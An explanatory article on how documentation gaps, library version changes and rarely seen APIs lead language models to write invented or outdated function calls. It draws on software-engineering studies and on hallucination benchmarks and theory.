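# How documentation gaps and API changes lead language models to fabricate technical claims

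## What a fabricated API claim is

A fabricated API claim is a statement about software, or a line of code that uses it, that a language model presents as fact but that is false for the version in question. The claim may involve a function that never existed or one that has since been removed. It can appear in generated code, where a single wrong name may stop the program, or in an explanation that a programmer acts on.

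### Libraries, signatures and versions

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They install libraries, collections of finished code for jobs such as drawing charts or solving equations. A program uses a library or an online service through its application programming interface (API), which is the set of functions, classes and parameters available to outside code. A function carries out one operation, a class defines a type of object with its own functions, called methods, and a parameter is a value that a function accepts.

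An API's signature is its name, the parameters it accepts, and which of them are required. For example, PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, has a least-squares function, which finds the closest approximate solution to equations that have no exact one. Its signature is `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B, rcond=None, *, driver=None)`. The caller must supply `A` and `B` but can omit `rcond` and `driver`, which have default values. The star means that the caller must pass `driver` by name. Passing any other parameter causes an error, though in Python the error usually appears only when the line containing the call runs.

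Developers publish a library in numbered versions, and a program runs against whichever version its machine has installed. Signatures can change between versions, so a claim such as "this function takes three parameters" is true or false only of a particular version. A breaking change is one that makes previously working code fail or behave differently. Before making one, developers often deprecate the API, which means announcing that it still works but that programmers should replace it because a later version may drop it.

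### What a model draws on

A language model writes code the way it writes prose, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each by its estimated probability given the text so far. The estimates come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights store the model's learned knowledge, which includes a great deal about popular libraries, but the model cannot search that knowledge for a function's name as it could search a catalogue.

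A model's training data also contains little or nothing from after the training cutoff, so its weights lack information about library versions released later, even if the data covered earlier versions thoroughly. The model's other source is the prompt, the text it receives with the question. Retrieval finds relevant documentation and adds it to the prompt before the model answers, without changing the weights.

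### Libraries as the facts of the world

Researchers usually call these errors "hallucinations", a word they use in several senses. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) give a precise one in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, a study of tools that check code without running it. They start from a textbook definition of a hallucination as a response "not faithful to the facts of the world", and take the facts to be existing libraries, APIs and any context the user has supplied. Hallucinations then include libraries that do not exist, functions that a library lacks, parameters that a function lacks, and data types that contradict a library's definitions.

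A syntax error is not a fabricated API claim. Miranda-Pena and colleagues compare it to a grammatical mistake, because a missing bracket breaks the internal rules of the programming language but misstates nothing outside it. One can find the missing bracket without installing any library. A call to a non-existent function is usually well-formed code that would work if the function existed, so one can find the error only by checking the call against the library.

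*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition, counting as a hallucination any plausible, syntactically correct output that is factually wrong, cannot run or does not do what the user asked. Under this definition, a correct call to a real function can be a hallucination if the function does not suit the task. The narrower definition is more useful for tracing causes, because checking the library can settle any dispute about whether a claim was true.

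Fabricated API claims are hard to measure precisely. Miranda-Pena and colleagues report that models used non-existent library features in 8.1 to 40 percent of responses to Python tasks that require libraries. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, all from 2025 or earlier. The range is based on four types of Python error: a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute and a type mismatch. These errors can have other causes. When the researchers examined 600 failures by hand, they traced many to the flow of data through the program, such as a calculation that returns one kind of table for a single column and another kind for two. On two of the three test sets, they traced more than a third to vague or ambiguous task descriptions. The range therefore probably overstates how often models made false claims about APIs, although it also excludes outdated calls that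 still run.

### Four errors that look alike

To a user, most fabricated API claims look the same: the code seems reasonable and then fails. Four different errors can produce that experience.

An invented API is a function, parameter or package that has never existed in any version. For example, suppose a model writes `tidebook.next_high_tide(port)`, using a hypothetical library that computes tide heights. If no version of `tidebook` ever had that function, the API is invented. A model can also invent a whole package that no package registry (a public store from which developers install packages by name) has ever listed.

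An outdated call was correct in an earlier version, but the library's developers have since deprecated, changed or removed the API. For example, PyTorch's developers deprecated the least-squares function `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq`, then deprecated that in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. PyTorch's release notes for versions 1.3 and 1.13 record the two removals. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a study of deprecated calls, which made up 25 to 38 percent of the completions that used either the old or the new API.

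| PyTorch version | `torch.gels` | `torch.lstsq` | `torch.linalg.lstsq` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (August 2019) | deprecated | current | not yet available |
| 1.3 (October 2019) | removed | current | not yet available |
| 1.9 (June 2021) | removed | deprecated | current |
| 1.13 (October 2022) | removed | removed | current |

Deprecation and removal have different effects. The 2021 change, PyTorch's *Deprecate torch.lstsq (#57743)*, left the function in place and added a warning on its first use. From version 1.9 until the function's removal in 1.13, a model that suggested `torch.lstsq` gave the user working code and was wrong only in implying that the function was still recommended. The same code fails in version 1.13 and later.

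The second move also changed more than the name. Wang and colleagues describe it as a relocation that left the parameters and usage unchanged, but according to the deprecation notice in PyTorch's *torch.lstsq* documentation, the new function takes its two main arguments in reverse order and returns different additional information. The old call was `torch.lstsq(B, A)`, and the new one is `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)`. Because both matrices have the same number of rows, code that adopts the new name but keeps the old order can run and solve a different problem, which is worse than failing. In the documentation's example, `A` has three columns and `B` has two, so the correct solution is a three-by-two matrix. The swapped call would produce a two-by-three matrix with no error message.

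A call that is valid only in a newer version is the opposite of an outdated call. Suppose the developers of the made-up library add `tidebook.height_range(port, start, end)` in version 3.0. A model whose training data covers 3.0 may well suggest it to the project that still runs 2.0. The failure can be puzzling because the function is real and appears in the online documentation. The last column of the PyTorch table shows the same problem. One function that Wang and colleagues found in public code guards against it by checking that PyTorch is at version 1.9.0 or later before calling `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

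The remaining error is calling a real API with the wrong parameters. Suppose `tidebook.height(port, time)` always reports metres, and a model writes `tidebook.height(port, time, unit="feet")`. The function exists, but it has no `unit` parameter. Miranda-Pena and colleagues describe a model that passed `punctuation_pattern` to `CountVectorizer`, a text-processing class in the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn. The class has no such parameter. This category also includes leaving out a required parameter and supplying arguments in the wrong order.

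These kinds can overlap because a function's parameters can change between versions. Miranda-Pena and colleagues present `use_line_collection`, which a model passed to the `stem` function of the charting library Matplotlib, as an imaginary parameter. However, the signature in Matplotlib 3.4 lists it as an ordinary parameter, Matplotlib 3.6 marks it as deprecated, and Matplotlib's *API Changes for 3.8.0* lists it among the removals. The model's call was outdated, and distinguishing it from an invented one requires checking the library's history as well as the installed version.

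*LibEvoBench* (2026), a test of how well models keep library versions apart, labels an API "anachronistic" if it is absent from the target version but present in an earlier or later one, and "unknown" if it appears in none of the versions examined. It grades parameters separately from names. The "anachronistic" label covers both outdated calls, which need new code, and calls from newer versions, which often need only a library upgrade. The reliability of the "unknown" label depends on the record of versions behind it.

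Methods belong to particular kinds of object, so a model can call a real method on an object that doesn't have it. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), which describes a checker for code that moves from old APIs to new ones, distinguishes this error from calls to methods that exist nowhere. The error counts here as an invented API if that kind of object never had the method, because the claim was never true.

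It is hard to tell from published counts how common each error is in current practice. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), a November taxonomy drawn from project histories, conversations with AI systems and interviews with developers, records 68 instances of a non-existing function or attribute, 32 of wrong parameters and 11 of a wrong library version or incompatible dependency. These counts cover reported problems but not the code that worked, so they don't give an error rate. The 68 missing functions and attributes may include outdated calls as well as invented ones, because a function that developers have removed fails in the same way as one that never existed. The taxonomy also records 36 instances of a real API that was the wrong choice for the job, which are mistakes but not fabricated claims.

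### What "confident" means

Writers often call these errors confident. Gao and colleagues use the word to separate hallucinations from ordinary mistakes, describing only hallucinations as "confident yet unfounded". Confidence could refer to the text or to the probabilities inside the model, which don't always match. Here, a claim is confident if its text shows no sign of doubt, whatever probability the model gave it.

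Under greedy decoding, the simplest way to choose tokens, a model outputs the most probable token at each step. A function name with a probability of 95 percent therefore looks the same in the output as one with a probability of 30 percent. Prose can include a caveat such as "I am not certain this exists in your version", but a function call can't, except in a comment beside it, so generated code looks certain by default.

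A high probability from the model does not make the claim true either. Wang and colleagues computed the probabilities that six open models gave to deprecated API names and to their replacements. The old names scored significantly higher when the surrounding code came from a function that used the old API, and the new names scored significantly higher when it came from an updated function. The probabilities followed the style of the surrounding code, which may not match the version the user has installed.

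### Three causes

Fabricated API claims have three main causes, all in the text that a model learned from or was reading. The first is sparse coverage, where the training data contains little or nothing about an API, as with the private company code that Gao and colleagues single out. The second is staleness, where the training data mainly describes an earlier version. The third is faulty documentation, where the text the model learned from or received is incomplete, wrong or out of date. The mistaken remark about PyTorch's unchanged parameters would be an example if a model relied on it.

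A wrong parameter can come from any of the three causes, and the error alone does not show which. *AI-Generated Code Issues* suggests another cause, in which the model mixes the conventions of libraries that do similar things. The remedy depends heavily on the cause. When coverage is sparse, the model lacks a fact that a page of documentation in the prompt can supply. When the training data is stale, the model has already learned an answer that was correct for years and may appear thousands of times in that data. The new fact then has to displace the old one, which does not always happen.

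*When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested this conflict by giving models information about API updates and asking for code. Among the failures in which the code did not adopt the update, 16.4 percent used only the old API and another 12.3 percent mixed old and new calls. Code that adopted the new name could still fail, and over half of the remaining execution failures came from incorrect use of the API, such as wrong parameters. If the documentation is faulty, adding it to the prompt can do harm, because it may be the source of the false claim.

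## Where API documentation falls short and how fast libraries change

Programmers have long struggled with incomplete and outdated documentation. Software engineering researchers have asked programmers about these problems, compared documentation with the code it describes, and tracked how libraries change between versions. Much of this work is older than today's language models, but it covers the same kinds of text and code that the models learn from.

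### What programmers find wrong with documentation

Robillard and DeLine (2010), in *A field study of API learning obstacles*, first asked Microsoft developers an open question about what made a new API hard to learn. Of the 80 who replied, 50 named an obstacle related to documentation, code examples or other learning resources, while 36 named the structure of the API itself. After interviewing 28 developers, the researchers asked 334 others to rate the severity of five kinds of obstacle, and they rated documentation obstacles the most severe.

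Developers rated reference documentation, which describes individual functions and parameters, separately from conceptual documentation, which explains how to use them together. Poor conceptual documentation was the more severe obstacle for 135 developers and poor reference documentation for 67. A developer who knows every signature in a library can still call its functions in the wrong order. Interviewees also saw little value in examples of a single call.

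Developers treated code examples as recommendations, which is a problem when the examples are old. One interviewee expected examples from the internet to run, but said, "I don't think they have the most recent way of doing stuff."

For *How API Documentation Fails*, Uddin and Robillard (2015) ran two surveys at IBM. In the first, 69 employees gave 179 examples of good or bad documentation from 131 documentation units, such as the entry for one method or an overview page, in 72 APIs. The researchers learned little from the good examples, because most respondents said only that the text had met their needs, but they sorted the usable bad examples into ten problems, counting a few under more than one.

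| Problem | What is wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | the description is missing from where readers expect it | 20 |
| Ambiguity | the description is mostly complete but unclear | 16 |
| Bloat | the text is too long | 12 |
| Unexplained examples | a code example lacks sufficient explanation | 10 |
| Obsoleteness | the text describes an earlier version | 6 |
| Inconsistency | documents for parts meant to work together disagree | 5 |
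| Fragmentation | the information is spread over too many pages | 5 |
| Incorrectness | some of the information is wrong | 4 |
| Excess structural information | the text repeats structure that programming tools already show | 4 |
| Tangled information | the text mixes in material the reader does not need | 4 |

In the second survey, 254 developers and architects rated how often they had encountered each problem in the previous three months and how much harm it had done. The most pressing problems were ambiguity, incompleteness and incorrectness. Among those with an opinion, 26.5 percent had encountered ambiguity frequently. Respondents rarely encountered incorrect documentation, but it was severe when they did. Each of six problems, all concerning content, had led at least one respondent to switch to another API. Both surveys covered a single company, and only about 10 percent of those invited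 replied to the first and 24 percent to the second, so the ranking is more informative than the exact percentages.

Two of the complaints show how documentation can lead directly to a fabricated API claim. In one, the documentation of a scheduling API listed a value called `prev_trigered_time` that was not available, so anyone who copied the name would have used something that did not exist. The other concerned the database system HBase, where `getServers()` returned a collection of server names in version 0.90 but a whole number in version 0.92. The function exists in both versions, but code based on the older documentation would treat the number as a collection.

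Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues had previously identified 162 types of documentation issue in developers' discussions and other project records. For the survey in *Software Documentation* (2020), they condensed these to 51 and asked 78 practitioners to select the important ones. Lack of clarity came first, at 88 percent, followed by missing documentation for a new feature or component, at 69 percent. Erroneous code examples and mismatches between code and documentation each drew 59 percent, and outdated examples 51 percent.

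Only 32 percent selected outdated version information, even though the version is the one label that would let a reader tell an outdated call from a current one. Most participants worked for a single automation company. The percentages measure which problems they considered important, which may differ from how often those problems occur.

For *Automatic Detection of Five API Documentation Smells*, Khan, Khondaker and colleagues (2021) worked with a group of students to label 1,000 entries from the official Java documentation, 950 of them chosen at random. They classed 275 as "lazy", meaning that the text added little information beyond the function's name. Such an entry would count as documentation in any inventory, but a programmer or a model can learn almost nothing from it.

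### Documents that fall behind the code

When a developer renames a function, code that uses the old name fails, but documentation can keep mentioning it without causing an error. In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) measured how often such mentions remain. They examined the wikis and README files of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a website that hosts open-source code. A README introduces a project and often explains how to install and use the software.

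The DOCER detector first searches a document for text that looks like code, such as names set off by punctuation marks. It then counts exact matches for each name in the project's code as it stood when the document was last edited, and again in the current code. If the count has fallen from one or more to zero, DOCER flags the name as outdated. In one project, for example, the developers had renamed the function `prettyShow` to `showPortrayal`, but the README still used the old name.

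Of the 918 projects whose documents mentioned identifiable code, 265 (28.9 percent) contained at least one outdated reference. Those references had been outdated for 4.7 years on average. However, DOCER flagged only 3.9 percent of all references as outdated. Among 1,879 of Google's projects, just 5.4 percent had an outdated reference, perhaps because those projects are generally smaller.

The researchers also followed 800 of the popular projects throughout their history and found that 82.3 percent had contained an outdated reference at some point. This is much higher than 28.9 percent partly because developers had since fixed many of the references and, in some cases, had restored many files they accidentally deleted.

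A weakness in the simpler check may also contribute. If a developer removes a function in March and corrects an unrelated sentence on its documentation page in April, the simpler check compares April's code with today's, finds no matches for the function in either, and reports nothing. The historical analysis catches this case because it tracks the number of matches through every revision.

Neither analysis can detect a change that leaves the name in place. If a function gains a required parameter or returns a different kind of value, as in HBase, its name still appears in the code and the count stays above zero. DOCER also raises false alarms, for instance when a list of past changes correctly mentions a removed function. When the researchers reported 19 suspected cases to 15 Google projects, four projects responded positively, four said the reports were wrong and seven had not replied.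 The 28.9 percent estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

Instructions can also become wrong while every name in them remains valid. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of youtube-dl, a video downloader whose README told users to update by running `youtube-dl -U`. In February 2023, a change at YouTube broke the tool. The developers fixed the code the next day but did not publish a new stable release, so users who ran the documented command still saw that they were up to date. Over the next three and a half months, people filed 670 problem reports, 518 of them about this failure.

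The same researchers found that developers changed the README in fewer than 1 percent of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Most code changes don't affect the README, so this rate alone doesn't show neglect. To look for neglect, the researchers had a language model recommend README updates, then examined recommended updates that developers had not made at the time but that matched a later edit. They judged that developers had overlooked 21.5 percent of these updates, or 6.1 percent on the strictest reading.

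Some instructions are wrong from the start, not outdated. Gao, Treude and Zahedi (2023), in *Adapting Installation Instructions in Rapidly Evolving Software Ecosystems*, studied 1,163 README changes in 400 projects. Developers made some of these changes because the code had changed, and others because the earlier instructions contained errors. The researchers also cite work on software tutorials in which more than half of the cases failed to run. Knowing a document's date would help with outdated instructions but not with those that were wrong when written.

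### Descriptions that contradict the code beside them

Developers often write a short description directly above or inside a function, and software can collect these descriptions into reference pages. They might be more accurate than a README, since anyone who changes the function has the text in view. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects written in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java.

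A language model given ordinary prompts to compare each function's description with its code reported a mismatch in at least 90 percent of cases, often because the description left out some detail of the code. Most such omissions are harmless, so the DocPrism tool asks the model separate questions about three kinds of mismatch: described behavior that the code does not implement, direct contradictions, and omissions. A conventional program then discards the omissions.

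DocPrism flagged 337 functions, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 211 of them, about 11 percent of the whole sample, had descriptions that did not match their code. In one TypeScript project, a function was described as returning the highest index plus one, but it returned the index without adding one. Of the individual mismatches they confirmed, 47 percent contradicted what the function did, 30 percent described features that did not exist, and only 7 percent involved a different set of parameters. Descriptions like these are more likely to mislead a reader about a function's behaviour than about its signature.

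The true share of mismatches is probably higher than 11 percent, because the researchers did not check the functions that DocPrism did not flag. However, the sample includes internal functions that outside programs cannot call, so the figure does not apply directly to published API documentation. In some mismatches, the description may be right and the code wrong.

Reading a function's code is not always enough to find an error in its description. `startsWithAny`, a function in the Java library Apache Commons Lang, checks whether a piece of text begins with any of several others. Its description wrongly said that it ignored capitalization. This mistake is hard to see because the comparison takes place in another function several steps away. In *CASCADE*, Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, whether the description and code disagreed, and it usually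 answered no.

The tool CASCADE checks a function's description by running the code. A language model first writes tests from the description, such as a check that "HELLO world!" begins with "hell". If the real function fails a test, either the description or the test could be at fault, so the model also writes a new version of the function from the same description. CASCADE reports a mismatch if the new version passes at least one test that the real function fails and fails none that the real function passes.

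The researchers tested CASCADE on 71 errors that Java developers had acknowledged and corrected. When they mixed these with an equal number of accurate descriptions, 88 percent of the tool's reports were correct. With nine accurate descriptions for every faulty one, which they considered more realistic, the share fell to 39 percent. In both settings, CASCADE found only 21 percent of the errors. It also found 13 previously unknown mismatches in other projects, 10 of which developers have since fixed. Tools like this can help maintainers, but using them to clean documentation before giving it to a model would leave most such errors in place.

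### How often new versions break old code

Many libraries follow semantic versioning, a convention for numbering releases. In version 2.4.1, the first number is the major version, the second the minor version and the third the patch. Developers must raise the major version when they introduce a breaking change. If every developer followed this rule, a call that worked in version 2.4 would also work in 2.9, and a model would need only the project's major version.

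How well developers follow semantic versioning depends on the language and on what researchers count. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (2023) reports violations in 28.6 percent of non-major upgrades of Go libraries. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) cites research showing that most packages in Cargo (Rust), npm (JavaScript), Packagist (PHP) and RubyGems (Ruby) comply, although developers misuse the convention in packages that have not reached version 1.0.0.

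*Breaking Bad?* (2021) re-examined libraries in Maven Central, the main Java registry. Earlier researchers had concluded that breaking changes were widespread regardless of version number, but the newer study found that compliance with semantic versioning had risen significantly over time. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that a non-trivial share of minor and patch releases in Maven and npm still contains breaking changes.

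Most breaking changes affect no client programs (those that use the library), because none of them use the part that changed. In the Go study, client programs relied on only 3.1 percent of the APIs that broke, yet a third of client programs may have been affected. Evidently, a few changes to popular functions cause most of the breakage. *I depended on you and you broke me* (2023) counted only the breaking changes that showed up in client packages on npm, and found that they had affected 11.7 percent of those packages. It also cites a study of Maven, RubyGems and Python's registry PyPI that found breaking API changes in 26 percent of the packages that supply code to others.

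These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be averaged into a single rate. Changes to popular functions probably matter most for fabricated API claims, because old calls to these functions appear most often in public code and users ask models about these functions most.

Some breaking changes produce no error. The 2026 review describes a Python data-science library in which changing one default parameter substantially altered the accuracy of a machine-learning model. Code that relied on the old default would still run, so running it would not reveal that a language model had stated the wrong default for the new version.

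### How Python libraries retire an API

Python developers have no common way of writing deprecation notices, which makes these changes harder to follow. *Characterization and Automatic Update of Deprecated Machine-Learning API Usages* (2020) found that practice varied between machine-learning libraries and even within a single library. Library developers did not commonly use the warning function that Python provides for this purpose. The researchers had to search the documentation for words beginning with "deprecat-" and "replace-", which gave them 112 pairs of old and new APIs.

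He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, collected a larger set of 830 pairs from 33 widely used libraries, including NumPy, pandas and Django. They drew the pairs from changelogs, the lists of changes that developers publish with each release. Only 38 of 165 sampled changelogs had a section for deprecations. In the rest, the researchers had to find deprecation notices by searching the other entries for words such as "moved" and "instead".

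An old name is often only a rough guide to where its replacement is. Python libraries consist of modules, and a program must import from the right one. The replacement was in the same module for 79.9 percent of methods, 55.6 percent of functions and 39.1 percent of classes. Most replacements kept the same parameters, but functions changed more often and in more varied ways than methods or classes. The reversed arguments in PyTorch's least-squares function are an example of how such changes can cause errors.

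He and Xiao also ran each old call in successive releases until it failed. In 68.6 percent of cases, the call still worked after the deprecation announcement. The other calls apparently failed in the announcing release or earlier, leaving users no time to adapt. For about 563 of the 830 pairs, developers removed the old definition in the release where the call stopped working, so at least two-thirds of the old calls had failed by August 2025.

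A library's source code does not always show whether a call works. SciPy's developers removed one old definition in version 1.8.0, but the call kept working because they added code to redirect it. In Gensim, a library for analysing text, one call stopped working in version 1.0.0, although its definition remained until 4.0.0. If a model was trained on Gensim's source code from between those versions, its training data included a complete definition of something users could no longer call in the original way.

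The 830 pairs probably represent the most orderly deprecations, because He and Xiao included an API only if the changelog named both the old version and its replacement. Their figures leave out APIs that developers removed without notice and those that had no replacement.

### How slowly other code follows

After a library changes, developers have to update the programs that use it. In *An Empirical Study of API Stability and Adoption in the Android Ecosystem*, McDonnell, Ray and Kim (2023) looked back at their 2013 study of Android apps. Android's API was then changing by 115 updates a month. In the study, 28 percent of the apps' API references were outdated, with a median lag of 16 months. Developers eventually upgraded 22 percent of the outdated uses.

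Developers may have good reasons to delay updating. An outdated call often still works, and McDonnell and colleagues found that code adapted to a new API was more prone to defects than other code. Salza, Palomba and Di Nucci found that mobile developers rarely update the libraries in their apps. In a survey of 73 developers, the main reasons for updating were to avoid bugs and stay compatible with new Android releases.

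Both studies concern mobile apps, and the Android figures are more than a decade old. Coding agents can now make many routine updates, so actively maintained projects may catch up with API changes faster, but outdated code from unmaintained projects can stay online indefinitely.

### What this leaves in the training data

Suppose the developers of the made-up tide library rename `tidebook.height` to `tidebook.level`, and 1,000 public programs use the old name. If the programs' owners upgrade at the Android rate, 220 programs will switch to the new name and 780 will keep the old one. Programmers would then have to publish another 560 programs with the new name before the two were equally common. Until then, public code used to train a model would contain more examples of the old name, even if the old name no longer worked. This would make the model more likely to write the old name, though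 Wang and colleagues found that the surrounding code also shifts the probabilities.

Training data can also contain contradictory statements about the same function. Some contradictions come from errors, such as a description of `startsWithAny` that did not match its code. Others arise because each statement is true of a different version of the library. In HBase, for example, `getServers()` returns a collection in one version and a number in another. If the text does not name the version, the statements do not show which one applies to the user's project. Labelling each statement with its version could remove this kind of conflict, but correcting errors in the documentation would not.

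Other APIs appear in hardly any public documentation or code. New features often lack documentation, and many reference entries give no information beyond the function's name. For a popular library, thousands of public programs can make up for a poor description by showing how people use the function. For a library with few users, a missing description may leave a model with no other evidence. Nearly all the measurements of code and documents above come from popular projects, so we can infer little from them about these less popular libraries.

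## APIs the model has rarely seen

A model's training data may contain thousands of calls to a popular function but only three to a function in a little-used service. The model can still write code for the rare function because it has learned how programmers usually name things.

### From a few examples to an invented name

For each token in the training data, training adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that token more probable in its context. Over thousands of calls to the same function, these adjustments add up, and the function's exact name becomes by far the most probable continuation wherever the surrounding code needs it. Three calls change the weights much less, so the model may learn the library's general style, such as the verbs that begin its function names, without reliably learning this function's name or required parameters.

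When a user asks for the rare function, the model still has to produce a next token. If no exact name is clearly the most likely, the choice depends mostly on the wording of the request, the library's naming conventions and similar functions in other libraries. Each token narrows the options for the next, and the result is usually a well-formed name, whether or not the function exists.

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform. Given an unfinished program containing the comment "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment", Google's open model CodeGemma-7B added a call to `get_latest_upgrade_details`, a function that does not exist. The correct function was `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. The model had apparently turned the first four words of the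 comment into a function name.

StarCoder2-15B, an open coding model, gave lower probabilities to the correct names of rare functions than to those of common ones. In several models, calls were valid much more often when the lowest probability given to any token in the function name the model wrote was higher. Token probabilities can therefore often show when a model has a weak memory of a function.

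### Error rates by frequency

Jain and colleagues built CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks, to measure how errors vary with an API's frequency. Each task requires a particular function from Azure or Amazon Web Services (AWS). The prompt imports the library, sets up the necessary variables, describes the next step in a comment and stops just before the call. The researchers wrote new tasks so that models could not have memorized the answers.

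The researchers estimated how often models had seen each function by counting its name in The Stack v2, one of the largest public collections of code for training models. They searched only files related to AWS or Azure and counted both calls and definitions. Functions with 0 to 10 occurrences formed the low-frequency group, those with 11 to 100 formed the medium group, and the rest formed the high group. Within each group, they chose functions with varying numbers of required parameters, so that the rare functions would not also be harder to call.

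The test compares each call with a stub, a dummy function with the real function's name and parameters but no working code. The call is valid if Python can match its arguments to the stub's parameters. A call fails if it names the wrong function, omits a required parameter or includes one that the function does not accept. The test does not check the values of the arguments, so a valid call could still do the wrong thing.

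The table gives the percentage of valid calls for six of the twelve models. HumanEval tests general programming with small, self-contained problems that require little knowledge of outside libraries.

| Model | High frequency | Medium frequency | Low frequency | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.02 | 22.67 | 5.24 | 32.13 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.39 | 37.33 | 11.61 | 31.44 |
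| CodeGemma-7B | 87.80 | 52.67 | 12.36 | 40.13 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78 | 57.33 | 24.72 | 44.15 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24 | 70.00 | 34.83 | 52.45 |
| GPT-4o | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 | 90.20 |

All twelve models did worse as frequency fell. For GPT-4o, the percentages correspond to 192 valid calls out of 205, then 118 out of 150, then 103 out of 267. The Stack v2 is only a rough guide to what GPT-4o learned from, since OpenAI has not published the model's training data. But StarCoder2 was trained on The Stack v2, and it shows the same decline.

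General programming ability made little difference to the rare functions, because it cannot supply a name that the model never learned. GPT-4o scored almost 38 points higher than DeepSeekCoder-33B on HumanEval but less than 4 points higher on the low-frequency group. Size helped more. The low-frequency score rose from 5 percent for the smallest DeepSeekCoder model to 35 percent for the largest, perhaps because larger models retain more from a few examples. Size may not help with every kind of name, however. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that larger open models invented package names for the Rust language about as often as smaller ones.

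GPT-4o failed on 164 of the rare-function tasks. In 87 of these it called a function that did not exist, and in 55 it passed the wrong arguments to the right function. Both errors are fabricated API claims, and together they occurred in 53 percent of all rare-function tasks. In the other 22 failures, GPT-4o called a real function that did not do what the comment specified.

These results come from models available in mid-2024. Newer models have probably been trained on many more examples of the functions that were rare then, so GPT-4o's 38.58 percent is not an estimate of how current models would perform on these tasks. The same problem could still arise with functions that are new or rare today.

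### How one false name affects the lines after it

A model's earlier output becomes part of the text it continues, so a false name can affect the code that follows. Jain and colleagues tested this with 171 Python programs that call AWS functions. They cut each program off right after a function's name and had three sizes of StarCoder2 continue it. Then they replaced the real name with a false one, such as `fetch_item` for `get_item`, and repeated the test.

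With the false name, the continuations were less similar to the original code. On a scale where 100 means identical, the largest model's average fell from 43.85 to 39.67, and the other two fell by 3.7 and 1.8 points. Some of this drop may come from memorization, since the programs were from The Stack v2 and the real name may have helped the models recall code they had already seen. A continuation can also differ from the original and still be correct. The test suggests that invented names can disturb later code, but it does not show how often this causes further errors.

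### A lower bound from facts seen once

There is also a mathematical reason to expect errors about rare facts, even if the training data contains no mistakes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts, which cannot be inferred from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch on a particular day.

The argument starts from Alan Turing's statistical method for estimating how much remains unseen. Suppose a model learns from 10,000 reports of lunches, and 2,000 of them appear exactly once. About 20 percent of the next reports collected would then be new.

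A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a forecast of 30 percent. A language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that probability of appearing in real text. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20 percent of its probability to lunches it has never seen. Because it cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, nearly all of that 20 percent goes to false statements.

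Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". In their setting, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. The singleton rate s is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N. The term δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

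Suppose a model learns birthdays from 100 million examples, and 20 million of the questions appear exactly once, so the singleton rate s is 0.20. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.005. The third is about 0.015. If the model is perfectly calibrated, δ is zero, and the model must give false answers at least 18 percent of the time. With only one million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the lower bound falls to 7.7 percent. For large training sets, the bound is close to the best possible, because the researchers describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above s.

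The bound predicts errors about facts the model has never seen. The number of facts seen once only indicates how many others are missing, so a model could remember every fact it saw once and still make the predicted errors.

The singleton rate is also a share of training examples, which can differ greatly from a share of APIs. In a library with 1,000 functions, half might appear once in the training data and half 100 times. The functions seen once would account for only 500 of 50,500 examples, a singleton rate of about 1 percent. If users asked about each function in proportion to how often it appears in the training data, errors could be rare overall. But CloudAPIBench deliberately includes many rare functions, so its high error rates neither confirm nor contradict the bound. A programmer who works with an obscure service every day also asks about rare functions disproportionately often.

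The result also depends on calibration, which is typical of base models trained only to predict text but can change during the later training that turns them into assistants. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid errors entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise saying "I don't know". Assistants could learn to say so more often when they don't know, although most tests give them no credit for it. In CloudAPIBench, GPT-4o was instructed to output only the API call, so it had little opportunity to express doubt.

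### What naming conventions change

The bound also assumes that nothing in the training data helps a model guess an unseen fact, which is often untrue of APIs. For example, a rare Azure function in CloudAPIBench has the comment "Send DTMF tones to the current call" (DTMF tones are the sounds of a telephone keypad) and is named `send_dtmf_tones`. A model could guess this name from the comment without having seen it, and such guesses may account for some of GPT-4o's 103 valid calls to rare functions.

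Kalai and Vempala discuss a similar exception, in which many people always eat the same lunch, so a model may learn their habits and make fewer errors. The simplest version of their bound requires every unseen statement to be equally likely to be true. They allow some variation, but the guarantee weakens as the likelihoods differ more. *Innovation* (2026) notes that under one of their weaker sets of assumptions, the bound guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements. Facts that follow entirely from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger, are at the other extreme, and a model has no statistical reason to get them wrong.

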